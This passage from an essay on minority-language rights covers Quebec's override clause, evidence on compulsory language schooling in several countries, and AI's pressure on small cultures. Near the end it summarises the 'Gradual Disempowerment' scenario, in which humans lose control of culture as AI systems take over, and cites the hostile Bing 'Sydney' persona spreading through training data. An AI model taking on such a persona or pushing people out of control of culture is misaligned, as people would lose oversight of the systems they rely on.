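A French speaker who wants to challenge these laws in court will usually face the override clause, section 33 of the Canadian Charter. According to Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, a legislature can override section 2, which protects freedoms such as expression and religion, and sections 7 to 15, which cover legal rights and equality. The legislature may renew each five-year override declaration as often as it likes. It can't override the right to vote or the schooling rights in section 23.

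This arrangement leaves French speakers with weaker constitutional protection against Quebec's language laws than the English-speaking minority has. The families in *Nguyen* won under section 23, which the legislature cannot override. The families in *Gosselin* relied on equality rights, so if they had won, the legislature could have restored the rule by using the override clauses in the Canadian Charter and Quebec's own charter of rights. The usual justification is that a majority can protect itself through elections. That is reasonable for the majority as a whole, but parents who want English schools for their children may be a small part of it.

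The most recent ruling on the clause concerned religious symbols, not language. Bill 21, which Quebec adopted in 2019, forbids certain public employees to wear such symbols at work, and the legislature invoked the clause to protect it from the start. On 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld the law. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that the merits of using the clause are for legislatures to decide, as CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports. A legislature can invoke the clause before a court rules against it, and without showing a pressing reason. The judges in *Ford* had already held that section 33 imposes only requirements of form.

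The judges struck down one small part of the law, the ban on face coverings for members of the legislature, because it violated democratic rights that the clause can't override. The English school board also argued that the law interfered with the minority's right under section 23 to control its own schools, but a majority rejected this.

Four of the seven judges held that courts may declare that a law violates people's rights even when an override is valid, although a different majority decided against making such a declaration about Bill 21. The declaration would leave the law in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis thought it could "promote democratic accountability" because citizens would learn which rights their representatives had chosen to override.

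Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this is settled law yet. Three of the four judges would have struck down Bill 21 on other grounds, and one of them, Justice Sheilah Martin, said she therefore did not need to make a declaration. On his reading, only Justice Nicholas Kasirer directly addressed the question and answered yes. Three judges answered no. The Court will return to the issue in March 2027, when nine judges hear an appeal about a Saskatchewan law on pupils' pronouns. Martin left the Court on 30 November, so three of the nine will be giving their views for the first time.

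Quebec's history offers some evidence of what a declaration can achieve. The Committee's decision in *Ballantyne* was much like a declaration, since the Committee found a violation but had no power to strike down the law. The decision came in the spring of 1993, a few months before the override on outdoor signs was due to expire, and that June the legislature changed the law instead of renewing the override. The decision may have persuaded the government, or the government may already have been looking for a reason to change the law. Either way, the override's five-year limit meant that legislators had to decide again, this time knowing that an outside body had criticized the law. Opponents of Bill 96 evidently remember this. CTV News' *Language law Bill 96 adopted, promising sweeping changes for Quebec* reports that a group of lawyers represented by Julius Grey said they would go to the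 United Nations if they had to.

Bill 96 will soon reach the same point. It has carried an override since it became law on 1 June 2022, according to Fasken's *Charte de la langue française annotée*, so the override will lapse on 1 June 2027 unless the legislature renews it. In May 2026 Fréchette promised to renew it early, calling the clause "the most important democratic tool for our nation", the radio station CKOM reported. The timing would also force the Liberals to take a side before the election. According to National Assembly of Québec records (2026), her government introduced a renewal bill on 6 May, and it passed in principle on 10 June and came back from committee the next day. If the renewal bill passed its final vote before the summer break, Bill 96 keeps its override into 2031. If it died with that legislature, the new government has until the end of May 2027 to act.

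The new premier seems unlikely to let the protection lapse. Five days after the ruling on Bill 21, he said that belonging to Canada put Quebec in a "defensive posture" in which it had to defend its own laws, according to Global News' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa* (2026). Parents and students bound by these laws may soon be able to win at most a declaration in court on grounds of equality or free expression.

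### Should the school rule bind French speakers?

The legislature could exempt families like Luc and Hélène's and keep the school rule for everyone else. The rule would then fit Levy's category of external rules almost perfectly. But officials would have to decide which children counted as French speakers, and parents would again have a reason to coach five-year-olds, this time in French. The exemption would also make the rule less fair to immigrants like the couple from Manila, because the province would be requiring them to join a community whose own families were free to opt out. If many did, the immigrants' children would have fewer French-speaking classmates to learn from and make friends with.

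Kymlicka could use this argument to treat the burden on Luc and Hélène as a by-product of protecting French from outside pressure, like Dana's inability to mortgage her house. He would still have to ask whether the burden is necessary, and either answer raises a problem for him. If few French-speaking parents want English schools, the burden is unnecessary because an exemption would do little harm. If many do, the burden may be necessary, but much of the threat to French then comes from its own speakers. That makes it harder to call the rule a protection against outsiders, unless every choice made under the economic pull of English counts as outside pressure.

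Taylor and Seymour would let Quebecers ask members to contribute to the survival of French, so they don't need to call the burden a by-product. *Nguyen* should bother both, because the rule is hard to present as a common effort when families with enough money can pay to avoid it. A legislature that followed Taylor might want to close the private route altogether, but section 23 prevents it from disregarding years of real schooling in English.

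Barry gives no extra weight to a culture's survival and would probably find too little reason to refuse Camille, since she already speaks French. A follower of Barry might object even more to making a child's access to a public school depend on where her parents went to school. The legislature could remove that inequality by opening the English schools to everyone or by closing them. Section 23 forbids closing them, and few English-speaking Quebecers would want that.

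Blake's account of when a language's decline is a wrong fits the rules on work better than the rule on schools. If French speakers once had to use English to get ahead because English speakers controlled the better jobs, the burden of repair should fall mainly on employers, as it does under the work rules. The school rule puts part of that burden on Luc and Hélène, whose own parents may have lost promotions to English speakers. Blake could support better French schools and a right to use French at work without accepting that an English school must turn their daughter away.

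Kukathas would reject the rule for everyone it binds, because a province is a government and not an association that people have joined.

If French-speaking parents face a collective action problem, they might choose the rule for themselves. Governments of several parties have kept it since 1977, which is some evidence that most French speakers accept it. But many other issues also decide elections, so they are weaker evidence than a secret vote among French-speaking parents of young children would be. Even such a vote would not settle the question for CEGEPs, because the person refused a place would usually be the student herself, who is too young to vote.

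## What compulsory language policies have achieved and what they have cost

Luc and Hélène's sacrifice makes sense only if the school rule leaves French stronger than it would otherwise be. If good French schools, free evening classes and French television would have helped French as much, the province had no reason to turn Camille away. Most of the evidence on what compulsion adds comes from Quebec, Catalonia, the Basque Country, Ireland and Wales, where governments have combined required and optional teaching in different ways.

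### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Politicians usually judge a language law by comparing figures from before and after it, but migration can change those figures even if nobody switches languages. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 800 speak French at home, 150 speak English and 50 speak something else. If 50 of the English speakers move to Toronto, the French-speaking share rises from 80 to 84 percent. If 100 people arrive from Manila instead, the share falls to 73 percent.

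Economic change can mislead in the same way. When Quebec adopted the Charter in 1977, a better-educated generation of French speakers was already entering the workforce, and companies had been moving their head offices from Montreal to Toronto for years. Both trends would have affected how much each language helped people earn, even without the Charter.

The figures also depend on who counts as a speaker. In the 2021 census, 17.8 percent of people in Wales aged three and over were reported as able to speak Welsh by the person who filled in the form. The Annual Population Survey, which uses interviews, has recently put the share at about 28 percent. In Quebec, *On the Planned Decline of English Education in Quebec* (Bourhis 2021) puts the share of people who speak French at home at 80.8 percent in 1971 and 80.6 percent in 2016. But the federal figure for 2016 was 79 percent, according to Castanet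 Kamloops' *French declines in Quebec*. The gap of about 1.6 points between the two figures for 2016 is larger than the apparent decline of 0.2 points since 1971.

To measure a law's effect, a researcher has to know how similar people would have behaved without it. Language laws rarely leave a comparison group, because they tend to apply to everyone at once.

### Enrolment in Quebec's schools

The Charter's effect is clearest in school enrolment. The Office québécois de la langue française's *Langue et éducation au Québec* (2017) gives the percentage of pupils in French schools by first language.

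| First language | 1971 | 1976 | 1986 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor English | 14.6 | 20.3 | 64.2 | 89.4 |
| English | 9.5 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 27.9 |
| French | 97.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 97.5 |

The share of allophone students attending French schools reached 76 percent in 1991. It would have been about 37 percent if it had kept growing as slowly as it did between 1971 and 1976. Olivier (2017) dates most of the increase to between 1976 and 1991. It took that long partly because children already in English schools could stay, and their younger siblings could follow them. By 2021 the share was 92.3 percent, according to Global News.

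The figures for French speakers matter most to Luc and Hélène. In 1971, when parents could choose freely, only 2.1 percent of French-speaking pupils in the province went to English schools, and 4.8 percent on the island of Montreal. By 1986 the provincial share had fallen to 1 percent, which suggests that the rule moved roughly one French-speaking child in a hundred from an English school to a French one.

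More parents may want English schooling now. Students can still choose their language of instruction at college, and the share of French speakers choosing English CEGEPs rose from 2.9 percent in 1981 to 5.8 percent in 2010 (Ciamarra and Lamarre, 2021, *Decline of enrollment in Quebec's English-language school sector*). If 5.8 percent of French-speaking schoolchildren had attended English schools in 2015, they would have numbered about 45,000 instead of about 19,500. About three quarters of the French-speaking pupils who held a certificate for English schooling that year used it. But their choices are a poor guide to what other families would do, because such pupils usually qualify through a parent who went to school in English, and parents who don't want an English school have little reason to apply for a certificate.

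If French-speaking families had been exempt, French schools would therefore probably have lost few pupils at first. They might have lost more later, if each departure made the next one easier.

The share of English-speaking children attending French schools has also risen, reaching 31.9 percent in 2021. Some of their parents chose French freely, but it is hard to say how many. Only 6.7 percent of English-speaking pupils with a certificate attended French schools in 2015. They account for about 5 of the 28 percentage points in the table. The rest were children who didn't qualify for English schooling or whose parents never applied, and the published figures don't separate the two.

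### French at home and at work

The language allophones speak at home has changed much less than the language they are schooled in. Statistics Canada's *The Evolving Linguistic Portrait, 2006 Census* shows that 24 percent of Quebec's allophones spoke mainly French at home in 2006, up from 17 percent in 1996, while 21 percent spoke mainly English. That was the first census in which more allophones had switched to French at home than to English. Many allophones came to Quebec as adults, so the school rule could not have affected them directly.

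Bélanger (2011) looked at a more relevant group, two-parent families in the 2006 census with a child under fifteen, to see what predicted whether allophone parents passed on French or English. The Charter helped explain who passed on French, but so did Quebec's selection of immigrants. The province had admitted many people from former French colonies or with a first language related to French, and such people tend to adopt French anyway. English still attracted many families, especially the best educated and better off.

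The share of Quebecers who speak mainly French at home has been falling since 2001 and was 77.5 percent in 2021, according to Statistics Canada's *In Quebec, the relative proportion of individuals who speak predominantly French*. The number of Quebecers who speak mainly French at home has grown over the same period, so most of the fall reflects the arrival of people who speak other languages.

The newest official figures come from a provincial survey of 44,634 people in 2024 and 2025. According to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Langue parlée le plus souvent à la maison* (2025), 71 percent of Quebecers aged fifteen and over spoke French most often at home, as did 42 percent of those on the island of Montreal. The provincial share is six points lower than in the 2021 census, but the two are not directly comparable because the survey told people that they could name several languages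 and the census did not. Including people who speak French and another language equally often raises the provincial share to 82 percent.

In the same survey, 73 percent of workers used mainly French to do their jobs, 12 percent used mainly English and 13 percent used both equally, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Langue le plus fréquemment utilisée dans les situations formelles au travail* (2025). On the island of Montreal, only 51 percent used mainly French. The figure for the whole province was 79.9 percent in the 2021 census, which used a different question, according to CTV News' *14% of Quebec workers use English more than French on the job*. The census has included language of work only since 2001, so it can't show what the Charter changed in the workplace after 1977. The Institut warns that the survey figures don't show which language workers would prefer, because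 the language they use depends partly on the task and on the other person.

### Earnings and departures

In the 1960s, French-speaking men in Quebec earned much less than English-speaking men, and one aim of the Charter's workplace rules was to change that. In *The wage gap between Francophones and Anglophones* (2008), the economist David Albouy found that the gap within Quebec narrowed by 25 percentage points between 1970 and 2000. But the gap between French and English speakers in Canada as a whole narrowed by only 10 points. The difference arose largely because English speakers in Quebec lost 15 points relative to English speakers in the rest of Canada.

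French speakers in Quebec did not benefit when English speakers there earned less than they would have in Toronto, so the 10-point figure is a better measure of what French speakers gained. Albouy attributes more than half of it to their rising education. He thinks falling demand for English-speaking labour best explains why English speakers in Quebec became fewer and lost ground in pay. The workplace rules could have reduced that demand, but so could the departure of head offices.

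French speakers' wages in Quebec may have begun to catch up with English speakers' before any language law. Dean and Geloso, in *The linguistic wage gap in Quebec, 1901 to 1951*, note that most research starts with the 1970 census, and they use earlier censuses to look for when the gap began to narrow. IEDM (2021), a free-market think tank in Montreal, emphasises educational reforms in the 1940s, which quickly raised French speakers' schooling. The provincial government's hiring may also have helped. *Another Look at the Francophone Wage Gap in Canada* (2010) found that French speakers in Quebec's public sector earned a wage premium between 1970 and 2000 that demand for French skills may not fully explain, which leaves open the possibility of discrimination against English speakers.

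Many English speakers left Quebec. Census figures show a net loss of about 52,000 to other provinces between 1971 and 1976, and about 106,000 between 1976 and 1981. By Bourhis's figures, the share of the population whose mother tongue is English fell from 13 percent in 1971 to 8.2 percent in 2016.

School enrolment shows the same break. Between 1971 and 1976, as families had fewer children, the number of English-speaking pupils fell by 8 percent and the number of French-speaking pupils by 14 percent. Over the next five years, the number of English-speaking pupils fell by 31 percent and the number of French-speaking pupils by 16 percent. The timing suggests that something drove English-speaking families away after 1976. The Charter may have done so, but Quebecers also elected a pro-independence government in November 1976 and voted on sovereignty in 1980. Families worried about either might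 have left even if the school rules had not changed.

Comparisons over longer periods can exaggerate the policy's effect on English schools. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that these schools once had about 175,000 pupils who would qualify under today's rules and now have 80,000 to 85,000, a fall of more than half. But the number of French-speaking pupils in Quebec also fell by 44 percent between 1971 and 2015, so low birth rates would have reduced English enrolment substantially anyway.

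Bourhis (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of Bill 101 on the English-speaking communities of Quebec*, concludes more cautiously that the laws "played a role" in weakening these communities and their institutions. That seems right, and it complicates any claim of success. Some of French's stability in Quebec comes from people leaving, as in the town that lost 50 English speakers to Toronto. A legislature should hardly count such departures as an achievement of its policy, though it can fairly claim credit when allophone children learn French.

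### Catalonia's requirement and the Basque choice

Spain provides a better test, because two of its regions reformed their schools in the same year and only one let parents choose. Under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, which lasted until 1975, all schools had to teach in Spanish. In 1983 Catalonia began making Catalan the main language of instruction in all public and state-subsidised schools, with children from Catalan-speaking and Spanish-speaking homes taught together. The Basque Country let parents choose between teaching in both Spanish and Basque, or mainly in one with the other as a subject.

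In *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation* (2008), Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues used surveys from Catalonia and the Basque Country to test whether people schooled after the reform felt more Catalan or Basque. They found that the compulsory policy in Catalonia had an effect, but they found none from the optional policy in the Basque Country. One explanation is that Basque parents chose schools that matched what they were already teaching at home. But the reform also initially put fewer pupils into regional-language classes in the Basque Country than in Catalonia. A policy with lower take-up will have a smaller average effect even if it changes each participant just as much, so the result doesn't show that choice makes the teaching less effective.

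In *Education, language and identity*, Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013) used a 2001 survey from Catalonia to count how many years of compulsory schooling each person could have had under the new system, a number that depends only on year of birth. People with more of these years felt more strongly Catalan, apparently even when their parents were not of Catalan origin, and were more likely to support parties that favoured decentralisation.

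In a survey taken in a single year, though, people who had more Catalan at school are also younger, and young people may feel differently about Catalonia for other reasons. Clots-Figueras and Masella dealt with this by fitting a flexible curve to the effect of age. Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025) repeated the analysis in *Bilingual Education and Identity* and found that the effect of schooling nearly disappeared when they used a simpler curve. They also criticised one of the measures for counting anyone who felt as Spanish as Catalan as having a Catalan identity, which put 87 percent of the original sample in one category.

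Caminal and colleagues then used surveys from 2014 to 2020, in which people born in the same year answered at different ages. Among people the reform had not affected, 38 percent said they felt only Catalan. Ten years of schooling under the reform lowered that share by about 5 percentage points. It had no measurable overall effect on support for independence or on whether people regarded Catalan as their own language.

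The average effect was small, but the effect on native Spanish speakers was larger. Among them, 15 percent of those unaffected by the reform felt only Catalan, and full exposure lowered this share by about 9 percentage points. The reform had no effect on whether native Catalan speakers felt only Catalan. Caminal and colleagues suggest that Spanish-speaking families reacted against the reform by working harder at home to preserve a Spanish identity. But they also cite research showing that pupils came to see Catalan as everyone's language rather than one group's. If children can learn Catalan without having to feel only Catalan, the same figures may be good news for the policy.

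Either way, the reform seems to have improved people's Catalan, especially that of Spanish speakers. In the early 1980s many of them knew little or no Catalan, while nearly all native Catalan speakers also spoke Spanish well. People who had more bilingual schooling later earned somewhat more, though they were no more likely to have a job. Some of that gain may depend on other parts of the policy, because the Catalan government requires Catalan for many public jobs. A qualification in Catalan can therefore raise one person's pay at the expense of an applicant who lacks it.

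Compulsory schooling in Catalan has not stopped the language's share of daily use from falling. In Catalonia's official language surveys, the share of adults who named Catalan as their usual language fell from 46 percent in 2003 to about 33 percent in 2023, although about 80 percent of adults could speak it in 2023. Heavy immigration explains much of the decline, and nobody knows how far the share would have fallen if the schools had taught in Spanish.

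Knowledge of Basque grew at least as strikingly, even though parents could choose the language of their children's schooling. According to the Basque government's surveys, about a quarter of people aged 16 to 24 in the Basque Autonomous Community spoke Basque in 1991, and about 71 percent did in 2016. Most parents had come to prefer schools that taught mainly in Basque. In the wider Basque-speaking region, however, use of the language in the street barely rose over roughly the same years. The Basque result is the best evidence that a government can spread knowledge of a small language without forbidding schooling in another. But the policy still involved some compulsion, because all pupils had to study some Basque and many public jobs required it.

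Catalonia's requirement is being contested in court. In December 2020 the region's high court ordered schools to teach at least 25 percent of the timetable in Spanish, and Spain's Supreme Court let the order stand the next year. The Catalan parliament responded in 2022 with a law that rejected fixed percentages. In September 2025 the high court annulled parts of a later decree that had strengthened Catalan's position as the normal language of teaching. These disputes are about how much Spanish a Catalan school must offer, so a win for the critics would not necessarily create the separate Spanish-language schools that some parents want.

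### Compulsory lessons in Ireland and Wales

Ireland has used a milder form of compulsion for much longer. Irish has been a required school subject since the 1920s, although most children take their other lessons in English. Until 1973, pupils also had to pass Irish to receive their school-leaving certificate.

In the 2022 census about 1.87 million people, or 40 percent of those aged three and over, said they could speak Irish. Only 71,968 spoke it every day outside the education system, slightly fewer than in 2016. The census also asked for the first time how well people spoke it, and more than half of the speakers said they did not speak it well. This supports the suspicion that many people who say they can speak Irish remember only a little from school.

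Compulsory Irish has probably achieved something. Without it, the 40 percent might be 10 percent, and the few parents who now want to raise their children in Irish might not know enough to try. But a pupil who spent three hours a week on Irish for thirteen school years of 36 weeks would have studied it for about 1,400 hours. That is a lot of time for a policy that leaves most pupils unable to hold a comfortable conversation.

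Wales also requires lessons, but it has many more schools that teach mainly in Welsh, and its language is stronger in daily life. In the Annual Population Survey for the year to June 2024, about 15 percent of people aged three and over were daily speakers, roughly half of those who said they could speak Welsh. People who learned Welsh at home tend to use it more often than people who learned it at school. The share of 5- to 15-year-olds reported as able to speak Welsh fell from about 40 percent in the 2011 census to 34 percent in 2021, although Welsh was a compulsory subject throughout. Parents usually answer for their children, and the 2021 census took place during the pandemic, so some of the fall may reflect what parents had heard their children say rather than a change in ability.

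The Welsh Language and Education (Wales) Act 2025 is intended to make compulsory schooling more effective at teaching Welsh. It sets a target of at least a million Welsh speakers by 2050 and places every maintained school in one of three categories: mainly Welsh, dual language, or mainly English and partly Welsh. Mainly English schools will have to provide at least 10 percent of their teaching in Welsh, though some may get a temporary exemption. By 2050, all pupils should leave compulsory schooling as independent users of Welsh, which means roughly that they can talk with a fluent speaker without strain on either side.

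The Act requires every school to teach some Welsh but leaves the mainly English schools open to every family. This resembles the compromise in which Camille attends the English school at the end of her street and studies French there every week. Many Welsh pupils start with almost no Welsh, so they may not learn much in 10 percent of the timetable. Camille already speaks French, so even a modest requirement might be enough to keep up her reading and writing.

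### When pressure produces a backlash

Compulsion can also make people cling to what it is meant to change. During and after the First World War, several American states stopped schools from teaching in German. *Backlash* (Fouka 2020) traced what happened to the children of German immigrants in Ohio and Indiana, whose laws specifically targeted German. It compared those who were of school age at the time with those slightly too old to be affected, then compared that difference with the same one in neighboring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws.

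The estimates in the working-paper version, Fouka (2016), are large. German-Americans schooled under the ban were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American, and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their children more German names, a change about as big as going from Ted to Adelbert. The reaction was stronger where Germans were a smaller part of the population, and where more people belonged to the Lutheran church, which ran many German-language schools. It was weaker or reversed among people with only one German parent. Fouka argues that parents who could no longer rely on school or neighbours to pass on their culture put more effort into doing it themselves.

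Other American research, summarised by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, found less dramatic effects from laws that required teaching in English. On average, these laws made almost no difference to whether immigrants' children became fluent, stayed in school or served in the army. They did improve English literacy among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or spoke no English. Most other immigrants' children were learning English quickly anyway.

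Fouka's border comparison is careful, but it can't completely separate the effect of the school law from the effect of the hostility that produced it. Mobs attacked German-Americans during the war, and a child in Ohio may have remembered both the attacks and the end of German lessons. If hostility was worse in the states that passed the laws, some of the backlash was a response to the hostility rather than to the laws.

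The American laws also took a minority's language away, whereas Quebec's school rule means Luc and Hélène's daughter is taught in her own language. Her parents may resent the rule and pay for an English tutor, but it gives them no reason to feel that their identity is under attack. The American findings are more relevant to people who have to use a language that isn't theirs, such as Quebec's allophones and Spanish speakers in Catalonia. The Catalan results partly fit this interpretation, since the negative effect appeared only among people from families that were not wholly Catalan. English-speaking Quebecers kept their own public schools, which may have prevented a stronger reaction.

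Large states have sometimes succeeded where Ohio failed. In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) lists nineteenth-century France among the cases in which school policy made a population more uniform. Caminal and colleagues argue that Catalan and Basque survived better than the regional languages of France partly because fewer children in Spain went to school. In the 1880s about 75 percent of French children were enrolled in primary school, compared with 42 percent of Spanish children. But French was also the language of the army, the civil service and most good jobs. A small nation that copies the French method has to make children learn one language while the economy favours another, so the French case probably overstates what compulsion can do for it.

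### Compulsion against supply

Laws have changed the language people are taught in and the languages they know much more than the language they speak at home, probably because officials can control schools but not homes. Optional Basque-medium schools taught Basque well enough to cast doubt on whether compulsion is needed for people to learn a language. Neither compulsory nor voluntary policies have clearly succeeded in changing home use. The case for compulsion is stronger where few parents would otherwise choose the language. Only a fifth of Quebec's allophone pupils were in French schools in 1976, and better French schools alone seem very unlikely to have raised this to nine in ten.

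Some groups have lost more than others. English speakers in Quebec lost schools, neighbours and some of their advantage in pay. The loss in pay was partly fair if the advantage came from privileges they should never have had. Allophones, whose first language is neither French nor English, lost the choice of English schooling but learned the language used in most jobs in the province. Spanish-speaking families in Catalonia lost schooling in their own language, though their children gained a second language that employers value. Little is known about what French-speaking children in Quebec lost when the school rule kept them out of English schools they would otherwise have attended.

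Quebec could measure some effects of its language policy by studying applicants to its English-language colleges (CEGEPs). Bill 96 caps enrolment at these colleges, so they turn applicants away. Where they rank applicants by grades, students just below the cutoff will be much like those just above it. A researcher could compare the two groups ten years later on their pay, where they live and what they speak at home. If the students who got in spoke as much French at home as those who did not, it would be hard to justify refusing anyone a place to protect French.

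Such a study would still measure only what happens when one student switches and everyone around her continues in French. To learn what happens when many switch, a government would have to compare whole districts. The trial with ten districts where minority-language schools were guaranteed to stay open and ten left alone could add ten where attendance was compulsory. Researchers would have to follow every child who started in a district, including those whose families moved away to avoid the rule. Otherwise, the compulsory districts would look successful merely because unwilling families had left.

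The researchers should also rely as little as possible on what people say about themselves. Observers could listen for which language children speak in playgrounds, as they do in Basque streets. Streaming data might also help, because teenagers choosing music in private aren't trying to please an official. *Écoute musicale en ligne* (2026), by Quebec's French-language commissioner, the Commissaire à la langue française, has already examined the place of French and of national artists in what people stream. The most important result, which language the first pupils speak to their own children, would take about 25 years to arrive.

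## Whether AI presses on small cultures from outside or through members' own choices

A school board can decide which language its teachers use, but it has little control over the software its pupils use at home. Suppose Camille is now fourteen and does her homework with an AI system made in California. It answers her in good French, but when she asks for help with a story about a family gathering, it suggests a Thanksgiving dinner in late November, when Americans hold theirs. Nobody requires her to use it, and she would be annoyed if somebody took it away.

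Kymlicka's rule is that a government may shield a group from outsiders but not from its members. His categories classify the measures a group takes, not the pressures it is under, so the rule can still apply when the company chose the defaults and Camille chose the tool. A law that made the company change its product for users in Quebec would be an external protection. A law that forbade Camille to use it would restrict a member, and would come closer to infringing a basic liberty than the school rule does, since people use these systems to read, write and ask questions. So a government can respond to pressure that works through members' choices without limiting those choices, if changing the tool is enough.

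### Software inside minority institutions

The legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that changing the tool's output would not be enough. They start from Kymlicka's point that a state can't avoid promoting some culture. Minority rights make up for this by giving minorities their own institutions, such as bilingual schools, where the majority's norms don't apply. Books and websites never threatened this arrangement much, because a minority school could choose its own library. They argue that generative AI does threaten it, because the cultural slant is in the model itself and a school can't avoid it by choosing different materials. A religious school that adopts an AI-assisted curriculum brings in a secular Western way of reasoning along with the software.

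Abiri and Towfigh explain the models' cultural slant in three steps. Developers train most models on text from the internet, which is mostly in English and mostly Western. Training compresses this text into billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can trace an answer back through them to a source or remove one culture's influence. Developers then adjust the model to make it safe and fair, but this changes the model's answers without removing what it learned from the text. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, because anti-discrimination law and cultural rights take effect too late.

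This account explains well why existing minority rights don't address the problem, but it makes the models sound more uniform than they are. Before the experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o offered Western suggestions by default, but Indian ones when the preceding text was recognisably Indian. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had three newer models draft workplace emails. The drafts contained about 10.5 indirect or apologetic expressions per 100 words when the request was in Japanese, and 7.8 when it was in English.

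These models had evidently learned the habits of more than one culture, and part of the problem is which habits they use by default when nobody specifies a culture. A company could fix that fairly easily for Japan or Quebec, but it could do much less for a people who have left little writing for a model to learn from.

### Whether a small community can build its own

Abiri and Towfigh also claim that a minority community can't produce a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes more text than most minority languages have. They call this kind of infrastructure "permanently beyond the reach" of the communities it affects most.

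Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a community can do instead. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. It used the recordings to train software that transcribes spoken Māori. It still controls the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, so outside companies can't simply take them.

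A transcription system is much smaller than a foundation model, so the project doesn't refute the claim as Abiri and Towfigh word it. It does show that a community can sometimes build what it most needs, in this case a way to search and teach from decades of recordings of its elders. Communities can also start from large models whose developers let anyone download and retrain them, and Abiri and Towfigh themselves cite a proposal to connect a large model to several small ones, each trained on one community's knowledge. "Permanently" is therefore too strong. But someone else still builds the large model and decides whether to keep releasing it, and a community with forty elderly speakers of its language could not repeat what Te Hiku Media did with 2,500 volunteers.

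Where nobody has done this work, poor AI tools can encourage language shift. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2025 benchmark, MMLU-ProX, on which the best models answered 80.7 percent of questions correctly in English, 58.6 percent in Wolof and 57.0 percent in Yoruba. Some smaller models scored below 1 percent in African languages. The essay's main text gives a wider gap, about 70 percent in English and 40 percent in Swahili, which doesn't match its footnote. A student in Lagos who gets a wrong answer in Yoruba and a right one in English will soon stop asking in Yoruba. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle a language with a few thousand.

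Quebec has a different problem. French is one of the world's best-documented languages, so Camille gives up little accuracy by using it. But she may lose the part of her culture that distinguishes Quebec from France and from English-speaking North America.

### Culture that needs fewer people to carry it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power, simply because AI comes to do most of what these systems now need people for.

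Their chapter on culture treats ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed people to carry it, which helped keep culture tolerable. Customs that benefited people tended to spread because their communities did well, and a custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. If AI systems can create, select and pass on culture, harmful variants could keep spreading regardless of their effect on people. Variants that AI systems process easily might also have an advantage over those that people value.

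Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Some models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Members' choices drive much of this process. AI systems offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and they cheaply produce songs and stories to suit each person's taste. Once many people use them, they become harder to refuse. If Camille's classmates all make and share videos with the same system, she can't give it up without missing part of her social life. She may be choosing freely among options that other people's choices have made worse, like the parents who leave a village school because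 they expect others to.

One outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools than ever, digital media spread their knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, yet their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same limited way beside a much larger culture that AI produces. The comparison illustrates the result but leaves out the cause. Indigenous peoples lost their influence largely because other people took their land and, in many cases, their children. On Blake's account, that history makes the loss a wrong. If a culture faded because its members preferred a convenient tool, they would not have the same complaint unless the tool's makers had treated them unjustly.

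*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far, but the objection is fair when applied to the most extreme outcomes, in which culture passes mainly between machines. Pressure on small languages requires much less progress.

The same technology could also relieve some of the pressure. With earpieces that translated well and without delay, Van Parijs's Flemings and their French-speaking companion could all keep to their own languages, and considerate people would no longer harm the weaker language by switching to the stronger one. But an allophone in Montreal with the same earpiece would have less reason to learn French, and Quebec has relied heavily on allophones learning it. A chatbot that patiently practises Basque with a nervous learner may give him the confidence to speak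 it in shops, or it may replace the neighbour he would have practised with. A model could even go on producing good sentences in a language after its last speaker had died, which would preserve the language as a pattern but not as a participatory good.

### What experiments on writing have found

Agarwal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects writers from different cultures. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

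| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program could tell which country the writer came from | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the leave request alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians' average time per text | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |

Agarwal and colleagues measured similarity with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. AI moved the Indians' texts towards the Americans' unaided writing about twice as much as it moved the Americans' texts towards the Indians' unaided writing, though both effects were small. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and to leave out details such as the worship of the goddess Lakshmi. The AI's suggestions saved the Indians about a third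 of their time, as the last row of the table shows, which helps explain why people accept them.

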